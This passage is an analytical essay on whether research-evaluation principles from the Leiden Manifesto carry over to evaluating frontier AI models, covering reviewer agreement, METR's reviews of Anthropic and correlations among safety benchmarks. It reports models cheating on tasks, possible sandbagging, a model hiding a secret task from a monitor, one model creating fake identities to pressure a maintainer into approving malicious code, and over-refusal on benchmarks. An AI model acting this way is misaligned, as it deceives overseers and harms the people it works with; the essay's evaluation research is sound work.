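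Cortes and Lawrence also checked what had become of the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, there was no significant correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may slightly underrate the reviewers, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to find, and citations are an imperfect sign of quality.

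More recent data suggest much the same. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agreed with one another more than human committees do. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree if both accepted papers for the length of their reference lists, and both would be wrong.

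### Do reviewers agree with citations?

For the UK's 2014 assessment, expert panels gave each publication between one and four stars. *The Metric Tide* found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between these ratings and citation indicators. Traag and Waltman (Waltman is also one of the manifesto's authors) objected that it had compared individual papers, although the assessment exists to judge institutions. They therefore compared, for each university and field, the share of publications that received four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year.

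Agreement was much higher at this level, because errors about single papers partly cancel out. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in clinical medicine, chemistry, public health and economics, but only 0.39 in mathematics. In physics the typical difference was about 3 percentage points. So if the panel had given four stars to 30% of a university's physics papers, citations would put the figure between 27% and 33% about half the time. The effect on funding would be larger than that suggests, because funding depends largely on the number of four-star papers. In physics, a university's number typically changed by 12%, and Oxford would have lost 22%.

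Using total numbers of top papers instead of shares would make the agreement look much stronger than it is. In mathematics, the correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.96, because a large department has more four-star papers and more highly cited papers than a small one, even if the two measures of quality give different results.

A fair test would also measure how much a second panel would have differed from the first. Nobody has run a second panel, so Traag and Waltman simulated one with assumed amounts of reviewer error. If reviewers are fairly unreliable, citations in physics agree with the panel about as well as another panel would. The result depends on that assumption, and reviewers in some fields had citation data, which may have raised the agreement.

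Even so, Traag and Waltman don't recommend replacing the panels, chiefly because universities might then pursue citations instead of good research. The case for the first principle therefore depends on what is being evaluated. Experts should lead when judging a single paper or person because the numbers are too inaccurate, but the numbers may be accurate enough for a whole physics department, where this risk is the better reason to keep experts in charge.

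The choice of experts also matters. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) looked at articles that different authors had submitted separately to the UK's 2021 research assessment. By its rough estimate, the same panel gave an article the same score 86% of the time, but panels from different fields agreed only 54% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance because the scale has few steps, and the panels' different criteria may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a distinguished scientist from another field may be a poor substitute for a specialist.

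### Three earlier extensions

Researchers have already applied the manifesto to indicators other than citations. Altmetrics, for example, count the attention research gets online, such as on social media. Bornmann and Haunschild (2016) went through the ten principles in *To what extent does the Leiden manifesto also apply to altmetrics* and concluded that all of them matter for altmetrics too.

Thelwall and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in 2022. The UK's funding bodies had asked them whether machine learning could predict the scores that panels give to articles. The team trained its system on provisional scores for 148,977 articles, using information such as citations, the journal, the authors' track record, and words in the title and abstract. In the fields where it was most accurate, the system got 65% to 72% of scores right. Accuracy rose to 85% when it scored only the articles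 with the highest-confidence predictions, but this covered 3,688 articles, less than 3% of the total.

They then checked their proposals against the manifesto. Letting the system replace reviewers would violate the first principle, and the system might mark down locally relevant research, which the third protects. They judged the second and seventh principles irrelevant to this part of the assessment. They thought the system satisfied the eighth, which warns against false precision, because it gave scores on a scale of three or four points. That seems too generous, because a whole number of stars is still misleading if it is wrong a third of the time.

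Thelwall and colleagues were willing to accept the breach of the first principle if the error rate was known and the people evaluated agreed. But they recommended only a pilot test, because the system would save little time and would encourage researchers to chase prestigious journals and add well-known co-authors. The ninth principle therefore influenced the decision more than the first, although the manifesto does not rank one above the other.

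In 2026 Thelwall returned to the question for large language models, whose scores match expert judgements better than citation counts do in most fields. He finds all ten principles still relevant, with adjustments. Openness, for instance, would mean publishing the model's name, version and instructions, although nobody can follow how it arrives at a score. The incentives also change, because an author might use one language model to rewrite an article so that another gives it a higher score.

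Thelwall adds two principles. Evaluators should weigh the costs and benefits of each method, and they should comply with copyright law when they feed articles to a model. He allows the first to override the principle that puts experts in charge if a decision is too minor to justify the experts' time.

### Are the principles too general?

Two of these three extensions found that every principle fits, which should make a reader a little suspicious. "Scrutinize indicators regularly and update them" would also fit school exams and restaurant hygiene ratings. If the principles apply to everything, we would learn very little from showing that they apply to AI models. Liverpool's managers and their critics could both appeal to responsible metrics, which suggests that the broad idea can be interpreted in many ways.

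Generality alone isn't a fault, however. Washing one's hands is good advice in every hospital because it prevents a known harm in a known way. The Liverpool letter was most useful where it was equally specific, as in its warning about citation scores for people with fewer than 50 to 100 publications.

The extensions also changed less than it may seem. They replaced citation counts with online attention, machine predictions or a language model's scores, but people were still judging research. Testing a frontier model changes the subject of the evaluation as well as the indicator, because the AI is being scored instead of doing the scoring as in Thelwall's work. Facts about papers and researchers that all three extensions relied on may therefore no longer hold.

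### A test in three parts

A principle transfers if it prevents the same kind of failure in AI evaluation as in research evaluation, and for the same reason. To find out, one can ask which failure the principle prevents, what it assumes about the thing evaluated, and whether that assumption holds for an AI model. Neither the manifesto nor its extensions contain this test.

The manifesto's warning about citation scores transfers easily. It guards against sacking someone over a difference that may be due to luck, and it depends only on the fact that an average of a few results is unstable, which is as true of 21 test questions as of 21 papers. The complaint that the h-index rises with age does not transfer, because it depends on citations accumulating over a career, and an unchanged model's score on a fixed test does not rise with age.

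Most cases are harder, because the principles rely on several facts about research that nobody needed to spell out in 2015. Five of them need checking:

1. There is a public record of finished work. Anyone with access to a library can read a researcher's papers and check a disputed citation count. A frontier model produces new answers whenever someone uses it, and outsiders usually can't inspect its training data or inner workings.

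2. Competent peers exist. Specialists can judge a paper because they do similar work themselves, even if the NeurIPS experiments show how often they disagree. With AI, it is less clear who the peers are, especially for tasks on which the model is better than its graders.

3. The subject persists for years. A university that judges a researcher wrongly can look again later, and the researcher will still be there. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months.

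4. The subject has interests to protect. At Liverpool, 47 people could have lost their jobs, so fairness to them was reason enough to let them check the data. In AI evaluation the developer has money at stake and the public may be in danger, but these interests can pull in opposite directions, and neither belongs to the model under test.

5. The record cannot change once the test is known. A researcher who learns of a new indicator can write different papers in future, or look for more citations, but can't rewrite an article that came out five years ago. A developer can retrain a model after seeing a test, and the model may behave differently if it recognises one.

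The answers can differ between ranking models and judging a safety claim, so each use needs its own check. In physics, for example, Traag and Waltman found that errors about single papers partly cancelled out over a whole department. Errors on single questions may also cancel out when an evaluator ranks models on thousands of them. This doesn't help when judging a claim that a model will not help anyone make a pathogen, because a thousand correct refusals do not cancel out one harmful answer.

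A principle can also have more than one reason behind it. Letting researchers check their data is fair to them, and it catches mistakes. If a model has no interests to protect, the argument from fairness doesn't apply to it, but the data still needs to be checked for mistakes. A principle that fails the test may still be good advice for AI, but the argument for it would have to rest on evidence about AI rather than on experience with research evaluation.

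## Can expert judgement lead, with scores in support?

The Leiden Manifesto's first principle (experts decide, with numbers in support) and its seventh (read a researcher's work) both prevent evaluators from pointing to a figure instead of making the decision themselves. Both depend on having work to read and someone competent to read it. With AI models, there is usually work to read, but few people are competent to read it, and their number shrinks as the models improve.

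### Reading a model's work

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the manifesto's portfolio is a set of transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did during its tasks. A score shows only whether the model got each task right, which it can do by cheating. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review revealed many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which a count of correct answers can't show.

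Experts can also attack a model or the systems around it, a practice called red-teaming. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified that.

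Reviewing a whole risk report comes closest to applying the seventh principle. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 50 pages on the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. It makes eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. METR has reviewed several of these reports. The first, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), put the risk of sabotage by two Claude models at very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and found most of the evidence clearly presented. Such a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim, and can object to a step in the argument even if every test result is correct.

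However, a model has no finished body of work, so the evaluator chooses the tasks and sees only a sample of what the model might do. A fair sample is enough to rank two models. But a safety claim also covers conversations nobody sampled, so reviewers have to consider how the developer trained the model and what safeguards surround it.

### Code that passes its tests

Software development is a good place to compare scores with expert judgement because project maintainers decide every day which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main coding benchmarks, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its solution. METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would have accepted the solutions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and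 would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them changes that people had written. Suppose, using invented numbers, that maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the AI's rejections must then come from the maintainers' strictness on the day, and dividing 35 by 70 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The real result of about half already includes this sort of adjustment. According to daily.dev, the rate at which maintainers would accept the AI's work was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejections were for untidy code, but others were for breaking other parts of the project or failing to do the main job.

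METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date for current models. The figure still shows how much an automatic grader's judgement can differ from an expert's on the same piece of work.

The automatic grader can also be too harsh. OpenAI found that some tests in such benchmarks check for one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. A benchmark can therefore both reject good code and accept bad code. These errors may partly cancel out in the total score, but they remain in the individual results.

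The gap between test scores and maintainers' judgements affects the ranking of models only if it differs from one model to another. If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing work, the order would stay the same. METR found some signs that the quality maintainers see has been improving more slowly than the scores, which would mean the gap is growing, but this was one of its weaker findings. The gap matters much more to a company deciding whether to let an agent change its code unsupervised, because the company needs to know how much of the work is good. Benchmark designers have responded by building the expert's standard into the test, as in FrontierCode.

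### Work that only experts can score

Some work has no automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what public models can do. On coding and optimisation tasks, where a program can check the answer, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the update's tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

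The first result would be stronger with a human comparison, because METR's staff know their own needs very well and might also turn down most designs from a bright human newcomer. Still, a composite index made up only of checkable tasks would not have shown this weakness, which is in the skill AI needs to take over the work of evaluators. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

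Training may explain part of the pattern. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, and less well when success is ill-defined or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. If that is right, the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train for, so scores on them will tend to overstate a model's general ability.

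### When measurement corrected the experts

The manifesto says numbers can correct experts' biases, and METR has found an example. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

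These people were experts judging their own recent work, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Reading more of the code would not have helped them, and only comparing their judgements with measured times showed the mistake.

A year later, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) concluded from a follow-up trial that newer AI does speed developers up materially, but that timing developers had become an unreliable way to measure the effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others held back particular tasks, which 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed reported doing (METR, 2026).

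For example, a developer might have ten one-hour tasks, of which AI would cut four to 15 minutes each and the other six to 54 minutes each. AI would save 36% of the time over all ten, but if the developer keeps the first four out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 10%. Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once on different tasks, which made the time spent on any one task a less meaningful measure. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably too low.

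With the trial running into problems, METR also surveyed people directly and published the results in May 2026. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

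That memory has also affected METR's reviews. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to questions like these. An expert reviewer rejected other experts' impressions because of an earlier measurement, which is close to what the manifesto recommends, although the measurement had more influence than "support" suggests.

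### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 is probably the fullest public example so far of experts judging a developer using scores as supporting evidence. It covered only how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can test them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw training data, headcounts, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR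 neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but used free access to Anthropic's models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with a clear specification. These are the main figures:

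| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace, in the judgement of most of the team | about 2 times the earlier rate; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
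| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | about 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The index alone could not have settled the matter. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index also does not show why scores are rising. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. These conclusions draw on interviews and internal records, so they depend on judgement much more than the 1.9 estimate does.

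Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number when asked about themselves. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, reasonably, given its trial. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the figure may be about right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review. Cotra reasons that progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, so if overall progress doubles while training runs grow as before, methods must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises only with the square root of the work, so researchers must be doing 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra then allows for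 the easiest discoveries having already been made, and arrives at about 10.

The match with the poll is less impressive than it looks, because it depends mainly on the assumption that the two inputs matter equally. Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast. The square rule then gives a speed-up of about 6 for researchers. If their work matters more than the experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the speed-up falls below 4, and if it matters less, with an exponent of 0.3, the speed-up rises above 20. A speed-up of 12 is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but so are many other numbers.

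Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had secured the right to say where redactions affected its findings, and wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

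### The August report and the threshold

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and its access to the private one clearly helped. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public statement that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

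The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. No benchmark could have revealed this problem, because the fault was in how the company had summarised its evidence.

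Even with METR's later estimate, deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold takes judgement. If progress runs at 2 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8 times. Anthropic could be considered short of the threshold if only AI's share counts, but it would have crossed if the test is whether AI is plausibly the main cause of a doubling, as it is for Cotra.

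Anthropic's position moved quickly. Early in November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reviews on November 5. On November 9 Anthropic tentatively concluded, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, that the model fell short of the threshold, and the next day it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

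The order of events can't establish that METR caused the change. Anthropic was already warning investors before the reviews came out, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On November 30 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Whether or not the review changed any decision, it gave outsiders a second opinion on a question that Anthropic had previously answered alone.

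### Who counts as a peer?

Most research fields have many possible referees at many institutions, but far fewer people can review a frontier developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for reviewers who are independent of the company and have expertise in testing frontier models, including the ways a test can mislead. The people with the most relevant experience tend to work for developers or get job offers from them. One member of METR's team received an offer from Anthropic around the time of the review and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has written most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

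The effort is also small. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and it covered one question at one company.

A developer has more power over an outside reviewer than a scientist has over a referee, because the developer controls access. It can withhold evidence and decide whether the same reviewer comes back, whereas a scientist who removed the most important pages of a paper couldn't expect it to be accepted. METR says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. To its credit, it criticised them anyway, but a reviewer with less of a reputation might keep quiet.

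Human reviewers can still be useful on the growing number of tasks where models outperform people. A maintainer can often see what is wrong with a piece of code more quickly than they could have written it, and a mathematician can check a proof they would never have found. The danger is greater when a model has a reason to hide a fault. In monitoring experiments described in its 2026 progress report, METR had one model watch another that was pursuing a secret second task. The models' relative strength affected how often the monitor noticed the secret task. People reviewing a stronger model may also have trouble noticing what it hides.

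A model may also try to influence its reviewers. Anthropic reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm. A researcher might also lobby a committee, but the manifesto did not have to consider work that could itself lobby reviewers.

### Panels, AI reviewers and longer access

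One remedy is to use more experts. At NeurIPS, shared quality and personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in reviewers' scores. If reviewers' opinions are independent, averaging *n* scores divides the variation due to opinion by *n*. Shared quality then accounts for half of the variation in the average score with one reviewer, three quarters with three, and nine tenths with nine. A modest panel therefore removes much of the effect of individual opinion, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, and the developers in METR's trial nearly all erred in the same direction. A panel of nine outsiders also wouldn't know what was in Anthropic's redacted evidence. Larger panels need more experts, who are already scarce.

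AI can supply some of that labour. Evaluators already depend on it to read transcripts, and it can also attack safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties run on its biological filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but a person can easily verify each discovery by trying the same prompt.

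Checking an AI judge is much harder when it finds nothing wrong. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the company's own assessment of the risk from misaligned models, and Claude is one of the models assessed. Such a review may find real gaps in the argument, which people can then check, but its approval is much weaker evidence. If Claude had a serious hidden fault, the fault could affect the review too, and even an honest AI judge may be poor at weighing arguments, as METR's philosophy task suggests. Using a different developer's model would reduce the conflict of interest, but that model might still weigh arguments poorly. AI judges are therefore most useful for finding problems that people can confirm, and for ranking models on large numbers of answers, where people can grade a sample to estimate the judge's error.

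Anthropic now gives METR's team access much like an employee's, and it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Evaluators who stay for months can learn which internal figures to trust and notice when a public summary is more reassuring than the private one. They may also change their minds. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But Anthropic still controls what evaluators may publish, and those who spend months alongside its staff may come to share their assumptions. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. That would avoid the redactions, though Congress would need its own experts to interpret the evidence.

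## Do several indicators tell more than one?

Experts who can review a frontier model are scarce, but benchmarks are plentiful, so the easiest way to improve an evaluation is usually to add another score. The Leiden Manifesto recommends using several indicators in its eighth principle, to get a "more robust and pluralistic picture", and again in its ninth, where a suite of indicators is "always preferable" because a single one invites gaming. The first reason holds only if the indicators are wrong in different ways, a condition the manifesto does not state.

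Some of the Leiden Manifesto's examples meet the condition. One very highly cited paper can lift a university from the middle of a ranking to the top if the ranking uses average citations, but it barely matters if the ranking counts how many papers are among the most cited in their field. An evaluator who looks at both figures will notice the discrepancy. The example of the historians in the psychology department doesn't meet the condition. Three indicators calculated from the Web of Science would have been no better for them than one, since all three would have left out their books.

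The manifesto contains no formula for this, but standard statistics supplies one. Suppose *n* indicators have errors of about the same size, and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. (A correlation of 1 means they always err together, and 0 means their errors are unrelated.) The average of the *n* indicators is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Here is what that gives:

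| Correlation between errors | 2 indicators | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | at most 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

Ten indicators whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would provide hardly any more. Two indicators with unrelated errors provide considerably more. An evaluator with money for one more test should therefore look for one with a different weakness from the tests already in use, even if it is no more accurate.

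### Shared ability and shared error

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between errors, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can observe the correlation between scores, but a high correlation between scores can mean two different things.

The scores on ten tests could all correlate at 0.8 for at least two reasons. The models may differ in ability, while each test adds its own unrelated random error. In that case the tests all measure the same ability, and they count as ten separate measurements. Alternatively, the models may be equally able, but long answers score higher on every test and some models write longer answers than others. The correlations could then look exactly the same, even though they come from an error that all the tests share.

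To tell these apart, an evaluator needs tests that differ in method. If the same model does best on a multiple-choice test, when a program runs the code it writes, and when a human reads its answers, a shared error is less likely to explain the result. Likewise, the agreement between citations and expert panels in physics was informative because counting citations and reading papers go wrong in mostly different ways.

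Even real shared ability has a drawback. Ten tests of one general ability measure it precisely, but they reveal little about anything else.

### How closely capability scores agree

Capability benchmarks agree a lot. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so the subject of a test makes little difference. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and reports that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists see the same pattern in human intelligence tests.

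Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose one test ranks three old models and three new ones 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and another ranks them 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4. The second test reverses the order within each generation, yet the rank correlation is 0.54 because both tests rank the same generation higher. That correlation would not help a buyer choose between this month's models.

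Benchmark scores also vary in some ways that general ability doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second pattern, of borderline statistical significance, in which models do well on agentic tasks but badly on vision and apparently mathematics. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low on its index while being very capable in its own domain.

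Most of the agreement among capability indicators is probably real. A program can check code and an answer key can check mathematics, and these two methods are unlikely to fail together. Agreement among safety tests is harder to judge.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

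Two popular measures of alignment correlated closely with general capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore safetywash, or present capability gains as safety progress, just by training a larger model.

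This is a good reason to deny the developer credit for safety research, but the model may still be safer. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, its users are better off whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that capable models cause fewer accidents, but add that they could do more harm if misused. They also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

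In the largest later test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems and grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models so similarly that they hardly counted as separate subjects. But safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often correlated weakly or even negatively, and several kinds of safety test correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

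BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how this can happen. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model.

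Desai and colleagues also found signs of shared error. They compared how strongly two tests' agreement depended on sharing a subject and on sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as subject did. When they divided the formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, sharing a subject no longer increased agreement. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like tests in which models had to refuse something. Five safety scores that a developer reports from the same AI judge may therefore provide much less evidence than five independent scores would.

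### How many kinds of safety are there?

Weak correlations between safety tests are not always a fault. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents that test different things, such as recognising danger in a record of another agent's actions and declining to carry out a harmful task. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models at declining harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records as harmless. Neither score can replace the other, so a developer choosing a model for an agent needs both.

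Small samples make such patterns easy to misread. With seven models, those two abilities seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of traits that could explain the results of eight safety benchmarks. One trait explained 47% of the variation among 134 models, and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused harmful requests more often were also more likely to refuse harmless ones that looked harmful, with correlations of about −0.7 between the two kinds of score.

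Averaging these benchmarks would favor models that refuse too much. Five of the eight test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one tests whether it answers harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100 on the five and 0 on the sixth, for an average of 83 across the six. A model that refused 80% of the harmful requests and answered 90% of the harmless ones would be far more useful but would average 82.

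*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, reports that honesty, resistance to manipulation and similar behaviours form one general factor, as capabilities do. If that holds up, a single alignment score would lose less information than the other results suggest. But the factor could reflect a real disposition or a shared method of testing, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

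### What people mean by "better"

Human votes have the same problem. In HUMAINE, a study run by the research recruitment company Prolific, participants talk to two unnamed models at once, then choose the better one overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, fluidity, and the combined category of trust, ethics and safety. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) analyses the choices of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom across 28 models, and puts the probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall at 95.6%.

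That figure measures confidence about one combined question, and many rankings below first place changed with the question. Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Even first place is unclear, because the paper's results put Gemini first on every quality, while its discussion puts a DeepSeek model first on communication style.

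Bhatia (2025), in *5 ways AI leaderboards should evolve, according to the experts*, an article on Prolific's website, reports a larger contrast, giving the top model a 98.8% probability of being best on the single score and only 41.9% across the separate dimensions. Bhatia attributes both figures to the paper, which contains neither, so they are poor evidence.

Another reason the safety votes were weak evidence is that people called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. They had chosen their own topics, often health, sport or cooking, and a model rarely has a chance to do anything dangerous in such conversations. Petrova and colleagues recommend special scenarios for judging safety.

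The five ratings are also less independent than they look. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five answers. People who like a model tend to rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. If all of that shared variation came from the halo effect, the five ratings would give only about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Some of it surely reflects real differences in quality, because a model can be good in several ways at once.

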